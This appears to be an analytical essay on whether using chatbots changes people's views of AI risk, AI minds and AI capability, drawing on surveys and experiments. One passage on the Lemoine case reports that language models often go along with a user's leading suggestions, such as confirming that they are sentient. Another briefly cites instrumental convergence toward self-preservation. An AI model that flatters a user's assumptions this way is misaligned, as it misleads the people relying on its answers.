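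Chatbot use is unlikely to explain why young people are more pessimistic. People aged 30 to 49 use chatbots far more than those aged 50 to 64 but are almost equally likely to expect harm. The pattern reverses across income groups, where those that use chatbots most are the least pessimistic. Asian Americans also use chatbots heavily and are unusually optimistic. Young people may have more at stake, because most of their working lives will fall within the next 20 years or soon after.

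None of these figures compares the views of users and non-users, and the results for each age group are consistent with users being either much less or much more worried than non-users of the same age. Among people under 30, the share of users who expect a negative effect could be anywhere from 21%, if every non-user expects one, to 73%, if no non-user does.

Hartley and colleagues found that American workers who use generative AI and those who don't gave similar estimates of job loss. This is some evidence against a large difference between the two groups' views of AI, but the estimates cover only jobs and the next two years.

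The Pew survey shows that many people use chatbots without liking them much. Among users, 61% said chatbots help them be productive, but only 36% enjoyed using them a great deal or a fair amount, and a quarter enjoyed it not too much or not at all. Among under-30s, 25% said chatbots help their creativity and 20% said they hurt it. The affect heuristic implies that using chatbots reassures people because they come to like the technology. If so, we shouldn't expect use to reassure people who see a chatbot as a slightly unpleasant necessity.

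### How selection can mislead

When a poll does compare users with non-users, a difference in age between the two groups can distort the result. In an invented example, 66 of 100 young people and 30 of 100 older people use chatbots, and in each age group users are ten percentage points less likely than non-users to be worried about AI.

| | Users | Worried users | Non-users | Worried non-users | Gap |
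|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 young people | 66 | 45% | 34 | 55% | 10 points |
| 100 older people | 30 | 30% | 70 | 40% | 10 points |
| All 200 | 96 | 40.3% | 104 | 44.9% | 4.6 points |

Pooling all age groups shrinks the gap in worry between users and non-users to less than 5 points, which could make chatbot use appear to matter little. The gap shrinks because 69% of users are young, compared with 33% of non-users, and young people worry more whether or not they use chatbots. The 36-point difference in the share of young people, multiplied by the 15 points by which the young worry more, gives the reduction of 5.4 points.

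Pooling the age groups can even reverse the result. If 60% of young users and 70% of young non-users were worried, and the figures for older people were 30 points lower, then 50.6% of all users would be worried and 49.8% of all non-users. Users would look slightly more worried overall because more of them are young, even though they were 10 points less worried than non-users in each age group.

Age can also make chatbot use appear to change beliefs when it doesn't. In 2023, 25.6% of Americans aged 18 to 35 said that some existing AI is sentient, compared with 10.7% of those aged 55 or over, according to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*. Suppose that, within each age group in the invented population, users and non-users believed this at the same rate. About 21% of users and 16% of non-users would then hold the belief, because the users are younger on average. An analyst who didn't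 account for age could wrongly conclude that talking to chatbots encourages it.

With real figures on worry, the distortion from age is smaller. Pew's overall results can be reproduced by assuming that its four age groups make up about 20%, 34%, 24% and 22% of adults. With those shares, if users and non-users of the same age were equally pessimistic, 41% of all users and 39% of all non-users would expect a negative effect on society. Age alone would therefore hide a true difference if users were about two points less pessimistic than non-users of the same age. Income would make users look less pessimistic, because richer people use chatbots more and worry less.

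Attitudes that people held before they used a chatbot are a much bigger problem, as the Danish panel shows. In spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, 62% of those who later tried it already thought that the benefits of AI in healthcare outweigh the risks, compared with 35% of those who did not try it. A survey that found the same 27-point gap in 2024 would have seemed to show that using ChatGPT makes people more positive about AI, even though the same gap existed before ChatGPT was released.

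The future users were also younger on average, more often male and better educated, but that probably accounts for only part of the gap.

### Changing views in Denmark and Switzerland

The Danish researchers expected ChatGPT to influence undecided people most, after some members of a patient panel said it had impressed them and changed their minds.

A survey panel included 2,236 people who were undecided about AI in healthcare in 2022. Of the 226 who later tried ChatGPT, 29% saw more benefits than risks by 2024, compared with 14% of those who had not tried it. About half the panel had diabetes, by design. The researchers adjusted for diabetes, age, sex and education, and weighted the results to match the wider population. After these changes, the odds of moving to "benefits" instead of staying undecided were 3.2 times as high among those who had tried ChatGPT.

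Undecided people who tried ChatGPT and formed an opinion usually formed a favourable one. But in an unweighted analysis, those who tried it were also more likely to end up seeing more risks than benefits, with odds 2.35 times as high as for those who did not. Among people who already had a definite view in 2022, those who tried ChatGPT were less likely to become unsure, but there was no evidence that trying it pushed them towards either side.

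The comparison group makes it hard to tell whether ChatGPT caused this. About a quarter of the people who had not tried ChatGPT had never heard of it, and the researchers counted anyone who had not heard of AI in 2022 as undecided. Many of those who stayed undecided may have paid no attention to the subject. People who had heard of ChatGPT but not tried it would be a better comparison, because they would be more like users in how closely they followed the news. The study also mostly reflects light use by older people, since the average user was 61 and only 13% of users said they used ChatGPT often.

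The panel as a whole became more negative. The share who saw more benefits than risks fell from 40% to 35%, and the share who saw more risks than benefits doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%. Both users and non-users shifted this way, though users shifted less.

Opinion in Switzerland moved the same way. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares a survey of 1,514 people in early 2022 with one of 1,488 people in summer 2023. Respondents rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions, such as setting an insurance premium, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job or releasing a prisoner. Averaged over the seven, the share of answers that were "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%. The share saying that a human should decide without any AI involvement rose from 18.0% to 25.5%.

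By the second survey, 45% of the Swiss participants had tried ChatGPT, so rejection of AI rose while many people were first trying a chatbot. At first sight, this conflicts with the Danish finding that undecided people who tried one tended to become more favourable.

They are compatible, because the Danish result concerns too few people to affect national opinion much. Only 226 of the panel's 5,899 members were undecided in 2022 and had become users by 2024. If trying ChatGPT caused the entire difference between 14% and 29%, it won over about 34 people, or 0.6% of the panel. The general decline in enthusiasm was several times larger.

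News is a plausible cause of that wider change. Baumann and colleagues show that the share of Swiss news articles mentioning AI tripled during the boom, and members of parliament raised the subject far more often. By the summer of 2023 only 3.6% of participants had never heard of ChatGPT, so the debate had reached nearly everyone, including the 55% who had not tried it. But many other things changed over those 17 months, and the researchers claim only that the drop in acceptance is associated with the boom.

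The questions also differ. The Danes weighed the benefits and risks of AI in healthcare, and someone could expect large benefits there but still refuse to let an AI decide on its own to stop a patient's treatment. In both Swiss surveys, about two-thirds or more of the answers favoured some mixture of human and AI decision-making, and stopping treatment was one of the decisions for which people found AI least acceptable. Baumann and colleagues also told participants to think of AI in use today and its obvious further developments, not machines that surpass human intelligence. Their results show who people think should make decisions, but little about how much people fear catastrophe.

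Swiss graduates kept roughly the same views, while people with less education became more critical. The Danes who tried ChatGPT were also better educated, so hands-on use might have kept the Swiss graduates from becoming more critical. But graduates also tend to have different jobs and read different news, and they were already the most accepting group in 2022.

American opinion on AI minds has not closely followed the spread of chatbots either. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports that mind perception and perceived threat both rose between 2021 and 2023. After that, the share who believe that sentient AI already exists barely changed, from 18.8% in 2023 to 17% in late 2024, although ChatGPT was gaining users quickly. This is only weak evidence against an effect of use. Perhaps 15% of adults tried ChatGPT for the first time over that period. If trying it had made each of them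 ten percentage points more likely to believe that sentient AI already exists, the national figure would have risen by only 1.5 points, too little to detect in a sample of about 1,100.

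## What developers and AI researchers believe

If contact with AI strongly affects people's judgements, the effect should be easiest to see among those who build or study it. But their judgements also reflect their training and choice of career, so comparing heavy and light users within a profession is more informative than comparing the profession with the public.

AI researchers are about as likely as the public to expect that AI will one day have experiences. Developers who use AI every day like it more than other developers do, but few trust it with important decisions. Neither finding shows that working with AI changed anyone's views.

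### AI researchers and the public

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. Most questions were about subjective experience, which the survey defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain.

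| | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability that an AI had subjective experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Median probability for 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Median probability for 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Median probability that no AI ever will | 10% | 25% |
| Think AI probably already has intelligence | 40% | 59% |
| Think AI probably already has motives and acts on them | 26% | 14% |
| Think AI probably already feels pleasure or pain | 11% | 6% |
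| Agree that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it | 46% | 59% |

The AI researchers were less willing than the public to call current AI intelligent, but more willing to say that it has motives, so expertise doesn't simply make people more sceptical of AI minds. Intelligence and motives both belong to agency, so a single agency score would have hidden this difference. AI researchers may also use the words differently. Someone who trains systems to maximise a numerical reward may find it natural to say that a system has preferences.

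The two groups also disagreed about what AI could do without subjective experience. Among those who gave an opinion, 73% of the public thought AI would need subjective experience to be as good a therapist as a skilled human, compared with 46% of AI researchers. For holding a convincing online chat, the figures were 33% and 21%. Members of the public are therefore more likely than AI researchers to take a moving conversation with a chatbot as evidence that it has feelings, so using chatbots could affect the two groups differently.

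The question about danger was whether subjective experience would make AI more dangerous, not how dangerous AI is. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity whether or not it feels anything should disagree with the statement, and so should someone who thinks AI is harmless either way. The 13-point gap therefore shows that fewer AI researchers think a capacity for experience would add to the danger, but it doesn't show that they are less afraid of AI.

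The groups also differed in nationality, since the public sample was American and the AI researchers came from several countries. Only 6% of the invited AI researchers took part, but a special interest in consciousness probably didn't draw them in, because the invitation said only that the survey was about AI. The public sample came from Prolific, whose members see less of a mind in AI and less of a threat from it than Americans in general do, so the true gap between AI researchers and the public on danger may well be larger.

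### Heavy and light users

Dreksler and colleagues also asked how often people used generative AI, from never to more than once a day. They estimated how beliefs varied with use among people of the same age, gender, religiosity and political views.

Among the public, people who used AI more were less likely to think that subjective experience would make AI more dangerous, and more likely to think that AI with subjective experience would treat humanity more morally. They were also more in favour of building such AI and more opposed to banning it. These analyses were exploratory, and Dreksler and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests. But if use had no link with any of the 14 statements about policy, risks and benefits, we would expect about one significant result by chance, and there were about six, all favourable to AI. The six are not independent, since someone who opposes banning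 such AI will usually oppose discouraging it too.

This could mean that using AI reassures people, as the affect heuristic predicts. But a general sympathy for technology and business could also explain both the heavy use and the opinions. Other results suggest this, because heavy users were more supportive of protecting the welfare of AI, with or without subjective experience, and of business corporations. Chatting with ChatGPT seems unlikely to make people more concerned about the welfare of corporations.

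Among AI researchers, use had no significant link with perceived danger. If use explained why they saw less danger than the public, we would expect the heaviest users among them to see the least. But the survey could easily have missed a modest link. Only about 240 AI researchers gave an opinion on that statement, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.18. There were also few light users. Of the 428 AI researchers in the forecasting analysis below, 57% used generative AI at least once a day and only 11% used it less than once a month.

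Use did go with earlier forecasts of subjective experience. The table leaves out two AI researchers who had never used generative AI.

| How often AI researchers used generative AI | Median year by which AI has a 50% chance of subjective experience | Number of AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Had tried it but stopped | 2088 | 27 |
| Every few months | 2055 | 19 |
| About once a month | 2050 | 44 |
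| About once a week | 2050 | 93 |
| About once a day | 2048 | 92 |
| More than once a day | 2043 | 151 |

Excluding the small group who had stopped using AI, the groups' median forecasts span only 12 years. People who used AI equally often disagreed by far more than that. Among those who used it about once a day, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 2034 to about 2098. Dreksler and colleagues warn that a few extreme answers distort the regression estimate, so the medians are a better guide.

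Daily use may have convinced some AI researchers that AI is advancing quickly. It is just as plausible that researchers who already expected fast progress were more eager to use AI, or that those who work on language models both use them more and expect more from them. Among the public, forecasts were not significantly linked to use. The forecasts are also about future systems, so they don't show that heavy users saw more of a mind in the chatbots they had.

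The more AI researchers used generative AI, the more weight they gave to an AI system's own reports when judging whether it has subjective experience. This could matter a lot if chatbots often claim to have feelings. On average, though, AI researchers gave those reports less weight than the public did (1.9 versus 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 4).

### Knowing the arguments

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found that those who knew least about AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Participants rated how well they knew four ideas from that research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. About 63% of participants had never heard of instrumental convergence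 or had only heard the name.

People who knew this idea better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (correlation −0.23). Another of the four ideas was scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

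Field measured familiarity with arguments about AI risk, not with AI itself. Someone could use a chatbot every day for years without coming across the phrase "instrumental convergence", or know the argument thoroughly without ever having used a chatbot. The most concerned participants knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so technical experience may go with less worry. But knowing the technical terms in the survey, such as "Markov random field", doesn't measure chatbot use either.

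A handful of safety researchers could have produced most of the correlation. Their average scores on the risk questions are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only about seven of them answered. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. If they made up 8% of the sample and rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence at 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, while everyone else averaged 1.1, the difference between the groups would alone produce a correlation of about −0.19, even if knowledge and concern were unrelated within each group. Most of these researchers came from an AI safety fellowship, which someone unconcerned about the subject would have little reason to join.

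Field also tested whether reading changes experts' minds by randomly assigning them one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention catastrophe. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that experts would worry more if they knew the arguments. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 per text, and a few minutes of reading teaches far less than knowing a field.

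In this group, 57% agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have welfare that people should care about. Answers to this question had little connection with respondents' other beliefs, so opinions about AI minds seem largely separate from opinions about risk. An expert who dismisses the risk of catastrophe may still think that AI could have a mind.

### Software developers

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, runs the largest repeated survey of developers. The figures below are from Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) and *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), Tech.co's *Survey*, TechRadar's *Developers are finding it hard to trust AI*, and Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026).

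| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | 83% |
| Favourable to using them | 77% | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Unfavourable | – | 6% | 20% | 22% |
| Trust the accuracy of the output | – | 43% | 33% | New question |
| Distrust the accuracy of the output | – | 31% | 46% | New question |

Developers' trust in AI fell as their use of it rose between 2024 and 2025. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives lower figures for trust, 40% in 2024 and 29% in 2025, but a similar fall. Stack Overflow says that a neutral option added in 2025 changed the distribution of some answers. This might explain part of the fall in trust, but it should also have reduced distrust, which instead rose by 15 points.

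In 2026, developers' use of AI rose a little further while favourable opinions recovered slightly, which doesn't fit well with the idea that developers trust AI less the more they use it. Daily users were also the most positive. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 71% of them viewed AI favourably, compared with 62% of all respondents. If about 60% of respondents used AI daily, then about 48% of the others viewed it favourably, more than 20 points below daily users.

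Both patterns could hold even if using AI lowers everyone's opinion of it. Suppose enthusiasts initially rate AI 90 out of 100 and use it every day, sceptics rate it 50 and use it once a month, and use lowers the enthusiasts' rating by 10 points and the sceptics' by 5. Daily users would still be much more positive, at 80 compared with 45, although both ratings had fallen. Alternatively, use might improve people's opinions while something else, such as pressure from managers to use AI, lowers opinion across the profession.

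The survey also doesn't follow the same people or draw a random sample. *Stack Overflow Survey* (Waters, 2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own channels. In 2026, 64% of respondents said they visited the site less for simple questions. Developers who are happy to ask a chatbot instead may have stopped visiting and so missed the survey, which would make respondents more sceptical than developers in general. The question about use also changed in 2026, according to Our World in Data, so the rise from 79% to 83% may not be real.

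Stack Overflow reports that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output in 2026, "a huge increase from 31% last year". This comparison is misleading because the answer options had changed. The 87% includes 48% who trust output when they can easily check it and 16% who trust it only for low-risk tasks. A developer who said in 2025 that AI output was unreliable could have chosen either of these answers in 2026 without changing their mind. Only 7% said they trust AI for many tasks, including important decisions, and another 16% trust it for many tasks but not for important decisions.

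The new question gives a better idea of what trust means to developers. They can often run code and see whether it works, so a tool that makes frequent mistakes can still be worth using. A developer who checks everything may use AI for hours a day and never need to trust it. Developers can also misjudge how much faster AI makes them, so the fact that they like it is not good evidence that it saves time.

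### Scientists

Wiley, an academic publisher, also found that scientists' use of AI and their doubts about it are both growing. Its release *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* describes an August 2025 survey of 2,430 researchers. A year earlier, 57% had used AI tools, according to Briefly's *AI gets more 'meh' the more you use it, researchers find*. Futurism reports that the share of scientists worried about hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) rose from 51% to 64% over the same period. It gives lower figures for use, 45% and 62%, perhaps because they cover a narrower kind of use.

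Scientists also became less impressed with AI. The share who believed it already exceeded human abilities at the tasks Wiley asked about fell from 53% in 2024 to less than a third in 2025, even though the models had improved. Many had probably expected too much in 2024, when 43% of scientists had never used the tools. Wiley likewise interprets the drop as a sign that scientists better understood what AI can and can't do.

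But early adopters remained the most optimistic, judging AI superior to humans in 59% of the tasks. If using AI steadily reduced people's confidence in it, early adopters should have been the least confident. They may have started out much more enthusiastic than the newcomers and lost only some of that enthusiasm, or they may have learned to use AI better. Wiley could distinguish between these explanations by surveying the same scientists every year, starting before they first use AI.

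In the first survey, ethics was a more common concern than hallucinations. The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds* reports that 54% were concerned about ethics in 2024 and 47% about data protection. Futurism says that anxiety about security and privacy rose by 11 points the following year. Of these concerns, only the one about hallucinations is clearly about the quality of the output. A scientist could worry about privacy because the tool is good enough that colleagues now paste confidential data into it.

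### Distrust and fear

Developers and scientists can lose trust in AI's answers and also become less afraid of AI, although headlines about falling trust can give the opposite impression. Distrust of output is the belief that a particular answer may be wrong, while fear of AI is about what it might do to people. A programmer who finds that a coding agent keeps making elementary mistakes has less reason to trust it, but also less reason to expect it to take their job.

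In Stack Overflow's figures for people learning to code, the share who were favourable to AI tools fell from 72% in 2024 to 53% in 2025, and the share with at least some trust in the tools' accuracy fell from 49% to 37%. But the share who worried that AI would replace jobs stayed at 15%, and the share who said they weren't worried rose from 58% to 64%. In Schmidt and colleagues' experiment, people also became more critical of a chatbot but less afraid of it.

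If agents become reliable enough for most developers to trust them with important decisions, those developers may therefore like the tools more and also fear more for their jobs. The Stack Overflow and Wiley figures above don't measure fear of an AI catastrophe.

### Individual cases

Some of the best-known evidence about contact with AI consists of stories about individual people. Like a medical case report on a single patient, such a story can show that something is possible and suggest what to study next, but not how common it is or what caused it. The stories are also a biased selection, because someone who becomes convinced that a chatbot is sentient is more likely to make the news than someone who uses the same chatbot and notices nothing unusual.

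The case of Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who thought LaMDA was sentient, does not show that talking to the model caused his belief. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, point out that Lemoine's questions assumed LaMDA was sentient. For example, he told the model he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. Language models often go along with such suggestions, so LaMDA's answers could have confirmed what Lemoine already believed.

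Reinecke and colleagues compare Lemoine's case to an experiment in which people walked through a virtual forest looking for other beings. There were none, but the experimenters told some people they had a 95% chance of meeting one and others a 5% chance. Those given the higher odds reported seeing more beings, and expectation mattered more than whether the forest was clear or misty. The analogy supports the idea that Lemoine's expectations affected what he saw, although a chatbot, unlike a forest, can reply to the user and agree with them.

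Other people with at least as much contact with AI have taken different public positions. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in February 2022 that the largest neural networks might be "slightly conscious". In 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". Suleyman was objecting to the research and its effects, so his remark doesn't directly show what he believes about AI minds. Executives also have commercial reasons to encourage some beliefs about their products and discourage others.

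Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, is a clearer case of someone changing their mind. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because it had advanced so quickly in mathematics. The change looks like ordinary learning, and we know the earlier opinion, the later one and the stated reason, which is more than we know about most users.

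But the evidence that changed Patel's mind was a series of mathematical results, which anyone could read about without using a chatbot. The change was also about AI's abilities, and it doesn't necessarily mean more worry about risk, since someone can expect superintelligence soon and look forward to it. One of Field's experts was more skeptical, writing that language models lack the reasoning needed to produce new knowledge and have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". AI's recent mathematical proofs have made the first claim outdated, but they don't settle the second. The two cases came more than a year apart, so some of the disagreement may be because Patel and the expert were judging different models.

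In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They work with AI, many depend on it for their income, and some may have used models that the public has not. The letter is therefore good evidence that close contact with AI doesn't reassure everyone.

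The letter can't show that contact with AI made the signatories more worried. Some may have joined an AI company because they were already worried and wanted to make the technology safer. The number of signatures also doesn't show what share of employees agree, since some who didn't sign may think AI is safe, while others may agree with the letter but fear for their careers. A request for tools to control the pace is compatible with a wide range of risk estimates, because even someone who thinks the risk is low might want them as a precaution. To measure the effect of contact, a company could survey its staff before and after they get access to a new model, giving a random half access first.

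Contact with AI alone predicts little about how someone judges its risks. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Field notes that Hinton and Bengio argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, while LeCun puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero. All three have similar training and decades of experience building the technology, so neither training nor experience can explain why LeCun disagrees with the other two.

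## How experience of weak models distorts judgements of capability

Even people who use AI every day can misjudge what it can do, because they see only the model they have, on the tasks they give it, and must guess the rest. One such error is capability underestimation, which means believing that the best current AI can do less than it can, often because one's experience is with a weaker or older model. Use can also make people too optimistic, especially about how much time AI saves them.

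### Judging AI as if it were a person

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge AI as they judge other people, a habit they call human projection. We can safely assume that an adult who can't work out 7 + 8 can't do calculus either, but a language model may fail at the easier problem and still solve the harder one.

In the first part of their model, people assume that an AI system has a single general ability, and that its chance of success rises with that ability and falls with the difficulty of the task. They therefore treat failure on an easy task as strong evidence of low ability, because able people rarely fail easy tasks, and success on a hard task as strong evidence of high ability.

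The second part is about difficulty. People know what other people find hard, but they know much less about what AI finds hard, so they mix the two:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

The parameter λ ranges from 0, where people know exactly which tasks are hard for AI, to 1, where they assume that whatever is hard for people is also hard for AI. This projection can be reasonable, since someone who knows little about AI has little else to go on, but it misleads people when different tasks are hard for AI.

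Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, got 82% right in August 2023 and did about as well on the hard questions as on the easy ones. That December, 911 people predicted how likely ChatGPT was to get particular questions right, and 222 others made the same predictions about a randomly chosen person. Accurate predictions earned a small bonus.

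Participants expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest. Their average prediction was 80%, almost exactly correct, but they could barely predict which questions it would get right. Their predictions explained only 0.2% of that variation, compared with 39% for predictions about people. Fewer than a quarter of participants had ever used ChatGPT, so these results reflect people's initial assumptions more than their beliefs after long use.

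Next, participants saw ChatGPT's answer to one easy or hard question, learned whether it was right, and revised their prediction for another question. As the model predicts, a failure lowered their confidence more if the question was easy, and a success raised it more if the question was hard. The regression results imply that a success on a hard question raised confidence by about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one. For failures, the difference was about 5 points. So the experiment gives stronger evidence that people are too impressed by successes on hard questions than that they are too put off by failures on easy ones.

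Strange mistakes also put people off in a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. Some saw mistakes that a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. Others saw odder mistakes, such as recommending a brand of baby food. A separate group of parents had rated the two kinds of answer equally useless, but trust fell 75% more after the odd ones. When offered a link to either Dewey or some parenting articles, 39% of those who saw the odd mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human ones.

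Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so some parents probably rejected a good tool. The effect on use is less certain because so few parents went on to use Dewey. Among those who saw odd mistakes, 1.3% did (about six people), compared with 3.3% of the others (about 15).

### What one failure should teach

This example shows how far projection can mislead someone. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is capable. On tasks that look easy, capable models fail 20% of the time and weak ones fail 50% of the time. The user correctly estimates the failure rate of weak models but thinks capable ones fail only 2% of the time, as a capable person would.

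The model then fails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is capable should fall to 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 29%. But the user takes the chance of a capable model failing to be 0.02 instead of 0.2, and gets about 4%.

The table shows whether more use would correct the mistake if the model is capable but fails one task in five.

| What the user has seen | Correct probability that the model is capable | User's probability |
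|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| 1 failure | 29% | 4% |
| 2 failures and 8 successes | 87% | 26% |
| 4 failures and 16 successes | 98% | 11% |
| 20 failures and 80 successes | Over 99.9% | Under 0.01% |

The more results the user sees, the more confident they become in the wrong conclusion that the model is weak. They believe a failure is 25 times as likely from a weak model as from a capable one, but a success is only about twice as likely from a capable model as from a weak one. Four successes therefore don't outweigh one failure.

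A sensible user would eventually question the 2%. Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people learn this kind of lesson. They had 117 participants make 60 choices about whether to give a mathematics question to a person or to AI, with feedback after each choice. People got 78% of the easy questions right and 23% of the hard ones, while AI got 66% of both. The best policy was therefore to give AI only the hard questions.

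After 60 rounds, many participants still assumed that whoever was better at one kind of question was better at both. The researchers had made the AI seem humanlike to about half the participants by giving it a name and showing its answers as if someone were typing them. In this group, 34% ended up giving the AI everything and 55% found the best policy, compared with 15% and 73% among those who saw the AI as a plain "black box".

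Here projection made people rely on AI too much. The result also suggests a link between judgements of minds and judgements of ability, since people who see a chatbot as a sort of person may expect it to have a person's strengths and weaknesses. However, the groups were small, and participants had little reason to think hard about the choice, because over ten questions of each kind, giving every question to AI would produce 13.2 correct answers on average, compared with 14.4 under the best policy.

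A later experiment didn't find that failures on easy tasks put people off an AI tool more than failures on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans a tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

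More failures led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the tool had failed on easy diagrams and 25 when it had failed on hard ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

This doesn't clearly contradict the earlier result. If an easy failure lowers confidence by 5 percentage points more than a hard one, it should lower the value of a 50-cent prize by only about 2 cents. Anthis and colleagues estimated a difference of 1 cent, with a standard error of 1 cent, so an effect of 2 cents is quite possible. Failures on easy diagrams also lowered people's stated expectations of AI in general slightly more than failures on hard ones did. In an exploratory analysis, the difficulty of the failed diagrams seemed to matter mostly to people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. Perhaps people who follow the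 subject already know that AI can fail at easy things.

The bids also suggest that people can react too little to mistakes. If participants had expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen, their bids should have been about 20 cents lower at the highest failure rate than at the lowest, because a 90% chance of winning 50 cents is worth 45 cents and a 50% chance is worth 25. The actual difference was 6 cents. Some of this caution about adjusting bids was reasonable, since ten diagrams are a small sample and participants had to write their own instructions for the tool.

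People don't fully excuse AI for failing where they would fail themselves. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated systems that look for people in images, and how hard the people were for humans to see explained only part of the ratings. Participants gave ratings of around 95 when a system missed nobody, but around 70 even when the people it missed were barely visible.

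### From one answer to the next

Outside mathematics, users have to guess, for example, from a model's answer about chemistry whether it can also help with law. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such guesses on 79 kinds of task. Participants predicted whether a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then change their prediction.

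When two questions were paired at random, seeing a model's answer to one usually didn't change how well people expected it to answer the other. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that would change people's expectations. It predicted that people would revise them more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

Participants sometimes overestimated the models as a result. After seeing a model solve an economics problem about saving and spending, they became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Meta's Llama-2 solved the economics problem and got the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of the players' positions in one football puzzle but failed an almost identical one.

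These errors aren't necessarily less harmful with better models. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well their answers matched what people would expect. GPT-4 scored highest if users relied on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, but lowest if they relied on it only when 99% sure. This was apparently because its good answers made people too confident about questions it would get wrong. The scores at the 99% threshold were close, from 0.379 to 0.392, and were based on a program's predictions of human beliefs. The result is a reason to doubt that capable models are always easier to judge, but not strong evidence that they are harder.

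*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be closely correlated, even after they had seen evidence to the contrary. They also tended to overestimate AI's performance relative to their own. Expecting abilities to go together can lead one user to dismiss a model because it miscounts the letters in a word, and another to trust its legal advice because it writes good poetry.

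### Experience goes out of date

Someone who judged a model perfectly could still be wrong about AI a few months later if, for example, the best agents went from completing a quarter of a researcher's longer tasks without help in March to completing half of them in October.

If many researchers each gave an agent two such tasks in March, and the outcomes were independent, about 56% would see it fail both (0.75² ≈ 0.56). In October, only 25% would. Anyone who gave up after two failures in March would have had a reasonable opinion at the time, but it would be badly out of date by October, and they would have no new experience to correct it.

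Judgements of capability also depend on the type of task. If an agent is good at one person's work and bad at another's, the two could use it in the same week and form opposite impressions, each accurate for that person's own work.

In a pilot experiment, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, randomly gave people one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, but someone who knew only Opus 4.6 would probably have underestimated what they could do with Fable 5.

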